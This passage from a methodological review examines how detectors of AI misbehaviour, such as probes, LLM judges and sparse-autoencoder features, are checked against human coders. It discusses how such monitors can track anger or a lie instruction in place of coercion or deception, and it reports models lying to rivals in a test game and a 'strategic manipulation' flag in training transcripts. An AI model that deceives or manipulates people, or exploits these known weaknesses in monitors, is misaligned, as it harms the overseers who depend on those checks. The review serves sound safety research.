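| Perfect detector agrees with one coder | 90% (κ = 0.80) | 90% (κ = 0.80) | 90% (κ = 0.80) |
| Majority of three is right | 97% | 94% | 90% |

Coders agree more when they make the same errors, but each coder's labels are no more accurate, and adding coders helps less. If all the coders mislabel the same 10% of examples, a detector that copies their mistakes scores 100% against their labels, while a perfect detector scores 90%. Shared errors are a risk with deception because people tend to believe what they are told.

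LLM judges can also share errors. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports that two LLM judges labelled 600 responses with a kappa of 0.80, but cautions that this agreement doesn't show the labels are accurate, since the responses have no established true label. To detect shared errors, researchers need some cases where they know the correct label by other means. Shen and colleagues had such cases because they had assigned the chatbots' hidden aims themselves.

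### Majority, adjudication or the full spread

A majority vote takes little effort and cancels out independent mistakes, so it works well when coders are competent and most disagreements are mistakes. But there may be no majority when coders have more than two options. In *CEI*, all three readers gave different answers on 94 scenarios. Researchers sometimes leave out difficult cases. For example, *Confidently Deceptive* excludes responses that people labelled "Unclear".

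Adjudication is better for questions with a right answer that careful reading or specialist knowledge can find, such as whether a model recognised that a task was impossible. The specialists in *DECOR* settled their differences by discussion, while Liu and colleagues had a third researcher decide. But a few decisions by one person can matter a lot. Liu and colleagues used the final labels to choose an LLM judge. The winner matched 94 of the 100 labels and the runner-up matched 89. The third researcher had decided nine of those labels, more than the five-label gap between the judges, so a different adjudicator could have changed the choice.

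If informed people really differ, keeping the spread of their judgements is more accurate than taking a majority vote. Suppose six of ten coders call the message about the locked account coercive. A majority vote would give it the same label as blackmail, while recording 60% preserves the difference. Users can then choose whether to catch everything that a fifth of readers would find coercive, or only what nearly everyone would.

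Measuring the spread of readers' judgments takes more than three coders. If 60% of suitable readers would call a message coercive, the majority of a randomly chosen panel of three would reject that label about 35% of the time. Careless errors also add to the spread and can look like differences of opinion, so researchers should test for causes of disagreement other than opinion before they interpret the spread.

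A single study can use all three methods. For coercion, an adjudicator could settle questions of fact, such as whether the sender could carry out the threat. A majority vote could correct slips on routine messages, and researchers could keep the full spread of labels for messages on which informed coders still disagree.

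## How have detectors been checked so far?

Researchers rarely test a detector on texts that trained coders have labelled. They usually use cheaper labels, either taking them from the prompt, for instance by labelling as deceptive everything a model writes under an instruction to lie, or having an LLM judge label the texts. People usually only check the judge's labels, on a few hundred examples or fewer, and sometimes a second model does this instead. The published score then measures how well the detector agrees with the judge, so its agreement with people remains unknown.

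### How agreement carries along the chain

Suppose an LLM judge gives the same label as people on 90% of 1,000 units, and a probe gives the same label as the judge on 95%. With yes-or-no labels, the probe's agreement with people then depends on how many of the 50 units where it differs from the judge are among the 100 where the judge differs from people.

- If all 50 are among the 900 units that the judge labelled as people did, the probe adds 50 errors of its own and matches people on 850 units, or 85%.
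- If all 50 are among the 100 that the judge got wrong, the probe corrects half of the judge's errors and matches people on 950 units, or 95%.
- If the two kinds of disagreement are unrelated, about 45 of the 50 fall among the 900 and 5 among the 100. The probe then matches people on 860 units, or 86%.

If the judge matches people on a share a of the units and the probe matches the judge on a share b, the probe matches people on a share between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|.

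Where a probe falls in this range depends on what kind of mistakes the judge makes. A probe trained on the judge's labels can't learn random mistakes, so it may be right where the judge made one. But if the judge labels every bluff harmless, the probe will probably learn to do the same, and most of its disagreements with the judge will be new errors. The probe could agree with the judge 95% of the time in either case.

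For the range to hold, both percentages must also describe the same kind of units. They often don't, because researchers check the judge on one set of texts and the probe on another, and remove the difficult cases from each.

### Checking the judge against people

Abdelwahab and colleagues, whose probes for ambition and envy were described earlier, took more care over this than most. They developed each definition much as content analysts develop a codebook. Each researcher independently labelled generated examples, using a draft definition and their own intuition, and the team then added whatever the draft had left out. GPT-4o wrote the examples for the final datasets and labelled them using a separate prompt. The team revised the labelling prompt until GPT-4o's labels matched the hand labels on more than 90% of at least 360 examples.

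| Concept | People who labelled | Examples used to check the judge | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 4 | 360 | 98% |
| Envy | 4 | 471 | 93% |
| Investigation | 1 | 500 | 92% |
| Democracy | 1 | 600 | 92% |

For ambition and envy, the four annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75 and could mark examples as borderline. Abdelwahab and colleagues then dropped every example on which the annotators had split evenly, and some on which three had agreed but somebody had doubts. This removed 37 of the 397 examples for ambition and 29 of the 500 for envy. The judge's 98% accuracy on ambition therefore applies only to fairly clear cases. If it had mislabelled all 37 dropped examples, its accuracy would have been 89%, though it surely did better than that, and an even split has no majority label to match. For investigation and democracy, only one person labelled the examples, so there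 is no measure of agreement to show how clear the cases were.

Another reason the accuracy figures are probably a little high is that the team used the same hand-labelled examples to improve the prompt and to measure the result. The prompt may therefore suit those examples better than new ones. Coders who revise a codebook face the same problem, and in both cases the remedy is to test on a fresh sample.

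On Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe matched the judge on up to 92% of test examples in the layers for which the paper gives exact figures. Combined with the judge's 98% agreement with people, that would put the probe's agreement with people between 90% and 94%. But the probe's test set was also filtered to include only pairs of texts that the judge had labelled differently. Running the probe on the hand-labelled examples could measure its agreement with people more directly, provided none of them were in its training data. With 360 examples and an accuracy near 92%, the margin of error would be about three points.

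A direct test would also expose any labeling patterns that the probe has learned from the judge. One positive example of ambition describes a startup founder "who had been pioneering technology for global events and conferences". The team defines ambition as a desire to achieve something through effort, skill or courage, but this sentence describes an achievement without mentioning a desire. Coders would disagree about whether the desire is implied. If the judge always labels such sentences as ambition, the probe may learn to respond to success.

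McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) relied on GPT-4o even more heavily in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They wanted to detect conversations in which a model's output could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples and rated the stakes of each from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in that rating. The researchers discarded examples rated 4 to 7 or with low confidence. They then had GPT-4o label six outside datasets in the same way, including conversations between doctors and patients and social media posts about mental health. Their probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and had an average AUROC of about 0.92 on these datasets.

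The study's main contributors checked the labels by rating 20 samples from each dataset, with two people rating each sample. Once converted to yes or no, their ratings matched GPT-4o's labels 86.7% of the time and each other 77.6% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4o's labels are consistent and in line with human judgment.

The figures fit that interpretation. If GPT-4o were always right and each person independently made mistakes 13% of the time, two people would agree on only 77% of samples. But GPT-4o may be right only in the sense that it matches this team's understanding of high stakes. The raters had designed the study and chosen the judge, so outsiders could read the same conversations differently. One dataset consists of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, and many of these prompts require cultural background knowledge. On this dataset, the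 raters agreed with each other only 58% of the time and with GPT-4o 75% of the time. These figures are very rough because they are based on about 20 samples per dataset.

McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may simply have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes, because the model labelled both the training and the test data. A systematic error in its labels would therefore not lower a probe's score, and could raise it, because a probe that copied the error would match the test labels better than one that didn't.

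At one threshold, the best probe flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations and caught 43% of high-stakes ones. Half of the conversations in the datasets were high-stakes, so the probe matched GPT-4o on (43% + 99%) / 2 = 71% of all conversations.

| Chain | Judge matches people | Probe matches judge | Probe matches people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 95% | 85% to 95% |
| Ambition | 98% | 92% | 90% to 94% |
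| High stakes, at a 1% false positive rate | 87% | 71% | 58% to 84% |

The last range is wide because the threshold is strict and the probe misses more than half of the cases GPT-4o labels high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues suggest a low-compute first filter that passes uncertain cases to a larger model, rather than the probe alone at that threshold. Many more false alarms would be acceptable in that setup.

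### Labels from prompts and from other models

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a character trait, such as being evil or sycophantic. Its developers proposed it for monitoring models during training as well as for changing their behaviour. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used the method to find out when such directions first appear in a model's training. It has four steps:

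1. Prompt the model to show the trait in some responses and to suppress it in others.
2. Have an LLM judge score each response from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence.
3. Discard responses that are incoherent or don't do what the prompt asked.
4. Average the activations for each group of responses and subtract one average from the other.

The labels initially come from the prompts, but the judge removes responses in which the model ignored its prompt. This is better than counting every response to an instruction to lie as a lie. However, a judge also decides whether the finished vector works. Researchers add the vector to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering, and the judge scores whether the trait becomes stronger.

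In the original work on persona vectors, the researchers compared their LLM judge's ratings with those of two people. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also compared their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, with human ratings and found high agreement, and they checked that their results held with a second LLM judge. These comparisons test the judge, because people rate what the model wrote. To test a vector as a detector, researchers would have to compare its readings with human codes for the same texts. Successful steering doesn't show that a vector is a good detector, since a vector that makes a model write more sycophantically may still give high readings on texts that aren't sycophantic.

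One published example shows how a judge can go wrong. The researchers asked an early version of a model, steered towards sycophancy, to continue a sentence about a man called Alex who has to assess an overly optimistic plan. The model wrote that Alex "would have been told that he had the greatest potential for achievement". The judge scored this 77 out of 100 for sycophancy, which the study defines as agreeing with the user regardless of correctness. But Alex receives the praise in this passage and doesn't agree with anyone, so a human coder following the definition would probably not have labelled it sycophantic. The model wrote poorly at this stage, so the example may not be typical.

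In the dataset described earlier of statements that a model believes to be false, Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. No person checked this estimate, which comes from another model's review. It is reassuring only if the two models make different mistakes. If 5% of the labels were wrong and the reviewing model shared 85% of those errors, it would catch only the other 15%, and the estimate would be 0.75%.

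Coders can't check the whole dataset, but they could label a random sample of the contextual falsehoods. The researchers could then check the second model's estimate against those labels.

### A direct test against human labels

The closest thing to a direct test concerns company reports rather than coercion or deception. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) used sentences from corporate reports and news articles, with 2,000 for each of the three "pillars" that investors use to assess companies. Three expert annotators had followed a shared set of rules to label whether each sentence concerned environmental, social or governance matters. Some sentences contained relevant keywords and others didn't, but a keyword didn't guarantee a yes, since "green" might describe a traffic light.

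The researchers ran the sentences through four language models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, and trained linear probes on the activations. They fitted one classifier to each layer and a final one to combine the layers' scores. For comparison, they tested several other methods on the same data:

- word statistics, which use only how often words and pairs of words occur
- the model's own answer to a yes-or-no question about the pillar
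- concept vectors, which come from a more complicated method of finding directions in activations
- an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a single list of numbers for a classifier to use
- smaller language models that other researchers had fine-tuned on financial text and these labels.

The table shows the share of sentences where each method matched the human label. For methods with several versions, it shows the best one.

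| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering no | 67.1% | 59.8% | 73.1% |
| Word statistics | 88.3% | 86.5% | 85.6% |
| Model's own answer | 93.0% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| Concept vectors | 94.0% | 86.8% | 84.6% |
| Embedding model | 94.3% | 92.5% | 83.6% |
| Linear probe | 95.1% | 92.2% | 86.4% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 95.7% | 93.4% | 89.7% |

The probes came close to the fine-tuned classifiers and clearly beat the concept vectors. Their scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the wording around each sentence partly by how well that wording worked on the same 2,000 sentences. When they trained the probes on 1,000 sentences and tested them on 500 others, the best probe on the social pillar reached 91.2%. The probes still beat the concept vectors in all 12 combinations of model and pillar.

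The probes also beat the model's own answer in all 12, by an average of 6.1 points. Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information that the model's response doesn't show. They may be right, but the comparison was uneven because the probe was trained on 1,000 human labels, while the model was given only a question and, for two of the pillars, a short definition. Some of the probe's advantage may come from learning where these annotators put the boundary between yes and no. On the environmental pillar, Llama-3.1-8B's own answers matched only 86.4% of the labels but had an AUROC of 0.97, so the model ranked the sentences well but put the boundary in a different place. A fairer comparison would give the model the annotators' full rules and some labelled examples, or at least set its threshold using separate data.

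From the published figures, the best probes have a kappa of about 0.89 with the human labels on the environmental pillar, 0.84 on the social pillar and 0.64 on governance. The annotators' agreement with each other, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.91, 0.93 and 0.87. On the environmental pillar, the best probe agrees with the settled labels almost as well as the annotators agree with each other. It does much worse on governance, and disagreement among the annotators can't explain most of that gap. Classifying by word statistics gives a kappa of about 0.60 on governance, so reading a large language model's activations gained very little there.

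Some of the governance labels look debatable. The annotators labelled a sentence about each director's "statutory duty to disclose actual or potential conflicts of interest" as not about governance, and one about the importance of human capital to online gaming businesses as about governance. Both were among the concept vectors' most confident errors. Hazenoot and colleagues want new experts to relabel such sentences before anyone decides whether the method or the label is wrong. The new experts should also relabel sentences on which the method and the label agreed, because if they relabel only the disagreements, any label they change will raise the method's score.

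The researchers also tested whether a probe's score reflects how much of a text concerns a concept, using ten-sentence paragraphs with zero to ten relevant sentences. When they averaged activations over all the tokens, the rank correlation between a probe's score and the number of relevant sentences was between 0.82 and 0.93. But this test covers only the amount of relevant text, and a coder who rates coercion from 0 to 4 usually judges severity. One explicit threat in a long message may deserve a 4. The dataset has only yes-or-no labels, so it can't show whether the scores would match graded human ratings.

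These results are encouraging for oversight, with some reservations. Experts rarely disagree about whether a sentence concerns the environment, which is a question about its topic. Coercion is something a speaker does, often without using any typical words, and the online recruits who looked for threats between AI agents had a kappa of only 0.39. In most of the tests, the prompt also asked the model about the pillar, so the probe read activations from a model that was already processing the question. A monitor on ordinary conversations wouldn't have that help. When the prompt contained only the sentence, probes that read the last token matched 83% of the governance labels on the three models tested this way, compared with 86% to 88% for the best prompt wording.

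### Testing a feature's name

Probes and features are checked differently because a probe is named before training and a feature afterwards. The usual automatic check scores a feature's name by how well a language model can use it to predict which passages activate the feature. When people rate names, they usually read passages that activate the feature and judge whether the name fits.

Reading the passages on which a feature is active measures the precision of its name, which is the share of those passages that fit the name. It can't measure recall, which is the share of all cases of the concept on which the feature is active. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages contain a threat, and a feature named "threats" is active on 20 messages, 18 of which contain one. A person who reads those 20 will find that the name fits 90% of them. But the feature is inactive on 32 of the 50 threats, so its recall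 is only 36%. It may respond only to threats of violence, while a different feature responds to blackmail.

The prediction test can miss this as well. Suppose the test uses the 20 active messages and 20 inactive ones, and the predicting model answers "active" whenever a message contains a threat. It classifies 18 of the active messages correctly. Only 32 of the 980 inactive messages contain a threat, so a random 20 will include fewer than one on average, and the model will classify about 19 of them correctly. The name therefore scores about 93%, although the feature misses nearly two thirds of the threats. To measure recall, coders have to find the threats first, and researchers then check how many of them activate the feature.

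Researchers can also compare a named feature with a direction found by other means. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla took steering vectors for 950 concepts and broke each one down into the features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B-IT. If the vector and the feature for a concept represented the same thing, that feature should be among the vector's main components. Across four methods of producing the vectors and five layers of the model, it was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The fault could lie in the feature names, the vectors, or the assumption that each concept has one matching feature. In any case, a successful test of a vector for deception is not evidence that a feature named "deception" also works.

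### Reviewing what the features flag

According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic flagged a training transcript when a feature's activation exceeded the 99th percentile of its activations on a calibration set. If the calibration set resembled the transcripts, each feature would flag about one transcript in a hundred even if none contained the concept it was named for. If 50 such features responded independently, about 40% of transcripts would get at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

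Reviewing the flags is therefore essential. Anthropic discards groups of flags that came from reading or fiction, which leaves a shorter list of transcripts to investigate. The "strategic manipulation" flag did point to a transcript worth reading, but a flag can be useful even if its name is wrong. To check whether that transcript contains manipulation, coders could assess it with a codebook and without seeing the feature's name.

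Reviewing only flagged transcripts also can't show how many manipulative transcripts the features missed. To estimate that, coders would need to review a random sample of unflagged transcripts, mixed with flagged ones so that they couldn't tell which were which.

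## Does the detector measure the concept or something that goes with it?

A detector can agree with coders because it responds to something that usually accompanies the concept. Suppose a test set has 100 coercive messages, 90 of them angry, and 100 harmless ones, 10 of them angry. A detector that responded only to anger would match the coders on 180 of the 200 messages, for a kappa of 0.80. The same detector would flag nearly every message in a company's complaints inbox and would miss politely worded blackmail.

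Anger is a nuisance attribute here because it is distinct from the concept but may occur with it and change the score. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence. They treat it as a question of construct validity, which is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the named concept.

### What counts as evidence

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) established the term "construct validity". A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that researchers can't observe directly but assume affects test results. In the paper's example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But if a psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic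 can reply that it may measure academic ambition. Finding that the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of the students' tenseness would support the anxiety interpretation, and finding no relation to the students' career aims would weaken the ambition one.

Cronbach and Meehl also warned that a criterion may be no more valid than the test it is used to check. They imagined a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, which is not obviously better evidence than the test score. Sometimes the test even proves more trustworthy than its criterion. People first judged thermometers by whether they matched the feeling of hot and cold, but we now trust thermometers more than that feeling because they proved more consistent and fitted physical laws better. A detector could likewise prove more trustworthy than human coders, but a developer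 would need comparable evidence to show this and can't assume the detector is right whenever the two disagree.

Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. He described two ways an interpretation can fail. The measure may be too narrow, like a coercion detector that responds only to explicit threats, or too broad, like one that responds to anger as well as coercion. A detector can have both faults at once.

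Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) applied these ideas to machine learning, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses their list of kinds of evidence to examine LLM judges. Four of these kinds of evidence matter most for a detector.

| Evidence | What to ask | For a coercion detector |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the cases cover the whole concept? | Include veiled threats, bluffs and threats against third parties |
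| Convergent | Does the score go with other measures of the concept? | Compare it with coders' codes for coercion |
| Discriminant | Does the score stay apart from measures of other concepts? | Check that it doesn't follow anger when coercion stays the same |
| Predictive | Does the score predict what the concept should predict? | See whether recipients give in, or later report the sender |

Agreement with coders is convergent evidence. Most published tests of detectors stop there.

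### Two scores with a perfect AUROC

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof that such tests can't settle what a score measures. Let T be 1 if a text contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let N do the same for the nuisance attribute. Now compare two scores:

s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, where 0 < α < 1

Under s₂, every text with the concept scores at least 1, and every text without it scores at most α, which is less than 1. So both scores rank every positive above every negative, which gives them an AUROC of 1. But only s₂ changes when N changes and T doesn't. With α = 0.6, four kinds of message would score as follows.

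| Message | T (coercion) | N (anger) | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry threat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Calm threat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Angry complaint | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Friendly note | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.8, both scores also match the coders on every message, so kappa can't tell them apart either.

Even if s₂ makes no mistakes, its response to anger matters to anyone who uses the score itself, for example to follow coercion over time. If the share of angry messages rose from 10% to 50% and the number of threats stayed the same, the average of s₂ would rise by 0.24, just as it would if coercion alone had risen by 24 percentage points. Real scores are also noisy. If each score had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, an angry complaint would score higher than a calm threat 17% of the time under s₂, but only 1% under s₁.

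### How much do real probes differ?

Klein then measured this in probes trained on the activations of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Klein used four pairs, each made up of a concept and a nuisance attribute. In the main experiment, the two were strongly correlated in the training data, with the nuisance attribute taking one value in 90% of the texts with the concept and in 10% of those without it. Each pair had 70 standard probes per model, which differed in layer, training method and settings.

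The test was to edit a text so that only the nuisance attribute changed, then measure how far the score moved. Crowd workers had written the edits for restaurant reviews, for instance by changing a review's comments on the food but not the service. A language model wrote the others. It swapped pronouns and first names in biographies, and in product reviews it replaced "doesn't work" with "fails" to remove a negation. Two LLM judges, which weren't told which text was edited, filtered out pairs in which something else seemed to have changed.

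Klein divided the average shift by the gap between the average scores of the two classes. A result of 0 means no net effect, and 1 means editing the nuisance attribute moved the score as much as changing the concept would. The table includes only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Texts | Concept | Nuisance attribute | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
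|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | Negation words | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | First-person words | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

Rewriting only the remarks about food moved one Qwen restaurant probe's "service" score 83% of the way to the opposite class. The best AUROC in that setting was 0.966, so the usual test gave no sign of a problem. On the biographies, 65 of the 70 Qwen probes were equivalent to the best, with an AUROC of about 0.998, yet the most sensitive probe responded to gender more than four times as strongly as the least sensitive.

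Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, moved the typical probe's score by only 0.01 to 0.06, so editing as such doesn't explain the shifts. (They were smaller edits than the crowd workers' rewrites, which makes this control weaker for the restaurant reviews.)

Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC doesn't reliably avoid sensitivity to the nuisance attribute. Among the better probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and that sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. Checking that a probe responds to the concept doesn't rule out the problem either, because the best restaurant probes all responded close to fully to edits of the service remarks, regardless of how much they also responded to food.

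The two product-review settings suggest that the sensitivity depends more on the sample a developer happens to train on than on how language normally works. Negation words are about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, whereas first-person words are equally common in both. When Klein imposed the same correlation on both kinds of word in training, sensitivity rose by 0.11 to 0.16 for first-person words and by 0.09 to 0.11 for negation. If probes simply learned whatever goes with a concept in ordinary language, they should have picked up negation much more.

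That also suggests fixing the problem by making the nuisance attribute equally common in texts with and without the concept. When Klein did this, the net shift for the best probes fell to within 0.08 of zero on the biographies and both sets of product reviews. It fell on the restaurant reviews too, but only to between 0.02 and 0.28 for Qwen. The typical Qwen probe had a net shift of 0.07 but an average movement of 0.25 ignoring direction, because some reviews moved up and others down. The directions for good service and good food lie close together in these models, so balanced data may not be enough to separate them.

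Developers who can't balance their data can instead label the nuisance attribute as well as the concept in a development set, then pick the probe that does best on examples where the two conflict, such as reviews that praise the service but not the food. For Qwen, this cut the average shift from 0.69 to 0.54 on the restaurant reviews and from 0.22 to 0.13 on the biographies, with almost no loss of AUROC. When the candidates included probes from which Klein had removed the nuisance direction, the shifts fell to 0.34 and 0.03. To do this for coercion, coders would only have to record anger as well.

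Klein also tried a dataset of online comments, where the concept was toxicity and the nuisance attribute was a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. The best probes trained on correlated data had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94, but it was below 0.5 on conflicting comments, which means they tended to rank harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. The main results exclude this dataset because the judges rejected most of its edits, but this comparison doesn't depend on edits.

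The exact sizes of the shifts are less certain than the pattern. Human labels were available only for the restaurant edits, where they confirmed 94% of the pairs the judges had accepted. Two other language models classified 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as having changed or broken the meaning. Klein tested only linear probes, so it is unknown how far sparse autoencoder features share the problem.

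### When the labels can't separate two concepts

If a concept and another feature go together in 90% of the training texts, a probe can still learn something about the difference from the other 10%, but it can't if there are no exceptions. Jayabahu studied a case without exceptions, using the game described earlier, in which a model should tell an ally the secret bit and a rival the opposite.

In ally conversations, the true answer is also the prescribed answer, so a probe trained only on them could be measuring either. In rival conversations the two labels are opposite, so any pair of conversations the probe ranks correctly for truth, it ranks wrongly for the prescribed answer. Its AUROCs for the two labels on rival conversations therefore add up to 1, whatever the model does. Jayabahu checked this at 751 combinations of model, training and layer and found only rounding error. This doesn't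 establish which label the probe will track better in rival conversations. In two models that gave rivals a constant answer, the ally-trained probe still ranked rival conversations fairly well by truth, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.97.

To separate truth from the prescribed answer, Jayabahu added conversations with rivals to the training data and labelled them with the true bit. The model also had to reply in a code that changed each time, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the next letter. Probes trained this way recovered the true bit perfectly, though they also had about twice as many examples. They can't have used a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and whether the user is an ally, because no such sum can express the rule that the true bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals.

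Even a probe that seems to track truth may only be reading a stored copy of the bit stated in the prompt. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, although the models in this version lied to rivals only some of the time.

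The same ambiguity affects deception probes trained on conversations in which researchers tell a model either to be honest or to lie. If the model lies in 2% of the first group and 90% of the second, the labels "told to lie" and "lied" agree on (98% + 90%) / 2 = 94% of the examples. When Jayabahu inserted replies that stated no value, so that none was a lie, probes could still tell the two instructions apart. A high AUROC on such data may show only that the probe detects the instruction.

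### A matrix for coercion

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several concepts by several methods and comparing all the correlations. One of their examples was a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of ordinary mental alertness that used different kinds of task. There was therefore little reason to believe that social intelligence was a separate ability.

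For coercion, methods such as trained coders, an LLM judge and detectors could each score the same messages for coercion, anger and formal authority (whether the sender invokes an official position). The correlations below are invented. Those in italics are between two measures of the same concept.

| | Coders: coercion | Coders: anger | Coders: authority | Judge: coercion | Judge: anger | Judge: authority | Detector: coercion | Detector: anger |
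|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders: anger | 0.24 | | | | | | | |
| Coders: authority | 0.16 | 0.00 | | | | | | |
| Judge: coercion | *0.72* | 0.22 | 0.14 | | | | | |
| Judge: anger | 0.22 | *0.72* | 0.00 | 0.28 | | | | |
| Judge: authority | 0.14 | 0.00 | *0.72* | 0.22 | 0.09 | | | |
| Detector: coercion | *0.61* | 0.68 | 0.09 | *0.54* | 0.60 | 0.08 | | |
| Detector: anger | 0.22 | *0.72* | 0.00 | 0.19 | *0.64* | 0.00 | 0.60 | |
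| Detector: authority | 0.14 | 0.00 | *0.72* | 0.13 | 0.00 | *0.64* | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Campbell and Fiske had four requirements:

1. The correlations in italics should be well above zero.
2. Each should be higher than the correlations of the same measures with a different concept scored by a different method.
3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different concepts scored by the same method.
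4. The relations among the concepts should look similar throughout. Here coercion should go somewhat with anger, since angry people do make threats, and slightly with authority, while anger and authority should be unrelated.

The coercion detector's correlation of 0.61 with the coders' coercion codes looks respectable by itself, and it meets the first requirement. It fails the second because the detector correlates more strongly with the coders' anger codes, at 0.68. It only just meets the third, since the detector's correlation with the anger detector is 0.60. The detector's correlation with the judge's coercion scores is lower than that, at 0.54. The coders' own codes for coercion and anger correlate at only 0.24, so the overlap between the detectors isn't explained by coercion and anger occurring together in the messages. The coercion detector doesn't have a similar problem with authority.

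A partial correlation shows what is left when coercion is held fixed. For the detector's coercion score and the coders' anger codes, it is

(0.68 − 0.61 × 0.24) / √[(1 − 0.61²)(1 − 0.24²)] = 0.69

For a good coercion detector, the correlation with anger would be close to zero when the coders' coercion codes are held fixed. With anger held fixed instead, the correlation between the detector and the coercion codes is 0.63. The detector therefore picks up coercion but also a good deal of anger, so retraining it on balanced data would make more sense than discarding it.

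Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, recommend checks of this kind for scores computed from text embeddings, which mix a concept with topic, style and length. They also prove that, under simple assumptions, unlabelled texts alone can't separate the concept from these other properties. Sparse autoencoders also assume that few features are active at once, so the proof doesn't directly cover them, but their features still may not match a codebook's concepts.

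If every threat in the sample is angry, the coders' own codes for threat and anger will nearly coincide, and the matrix can't separate the two. Researchers should therefore look for calm threats and furious but harmless complaints. The methods should also be as different as possible, because an LLM judge that labelled the detector's training data will share the detector's mistakes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a similar matrix on 25 models and treated human ratings as its main criterion for a similar reason, because LLM judges may have the same biases as the models they rate.

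### Three paired edits

A correlation between anger and the detector's score may have another explanation, such as a third attribute that goes with both. Editing one attribute of a message is a more direct test, because everything else stays the same.

| What changes | Before | After | The score should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | "For God's sake, sign the form today or I'm telling HR about Lisbon!" | "Please sign the form today, or I'll be telling HR about Lisbon." | Stay the same |
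| Formal authority | "As head of your department, I need this signed today, or I'm telling HR about Lisbon." | "As your neighbour down the hall, I need this signed today, or I'm telling HR about Lisbon." | Stay the same |
| Coercion | "Please sign the form today, or I'll be telling HR about Lisbon." | "Please sign the form today. I'll be telling HR about Lisbon either way." | Fall |

The authority edit uses a report to HR because anyone in the company could make one. If the threat were dismissal, a neighbour down the hall couldn't carry it out, so the edit would change the coercion as well as the authority. The last edit keeps almost all the words, but the consequence no longer depends on what the recipient does, so the message isn't coercive under the codebook's rules. Researchers would need many such pairs, in both directions, along with placebo edits such as replacing "form" with "document".

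The third edit is essential because a detector that gave every message the same score would pass the first two. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found a milder version of this problem in LLM judges. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. When an edit changed only the formatting, tone or word order, the verdict stayed the same 94.5% of the time. When an edit made the claim stronger or broader, the verdict should have changed, but it did so only 31.9% of the time. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict in 21% of cases.

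Chen and colleagues had three people check all 478 edited pairs without knowing which version was the original. The check was needed because the annotators couldn't agree that two kinds of supposedly harmless edit were harmless. In one kind, the language model had padded sentences with phrases like "as is well known", which add a claim. Coders should check coercion edits in the same way. Some may think a polite threat is less coercive than a shouted one, and the codebook would have to settle whether it is before results from the anger edit could count against a detector.

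### Correct codes for the wrong reasons

LLM judges can also measure something other than the intended concept. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) warns that a language model given a full codebook may ignore the definitions and rely on the idea of the concept it acquired in training. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, collects evidence that this can seriously distort results. In one of the studies Pita cites, by Ashwin and colleagues, four language models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For 10 of the 19 codes, the models' errors depended on who was speaking. For low educational ambition, the bias was large enough to produce a difference between refugees and hosts that wasn't in the interviews. The task itself wasn't the problem, since a classifier trained on human codes for the same interviews had biased errors on only one code.

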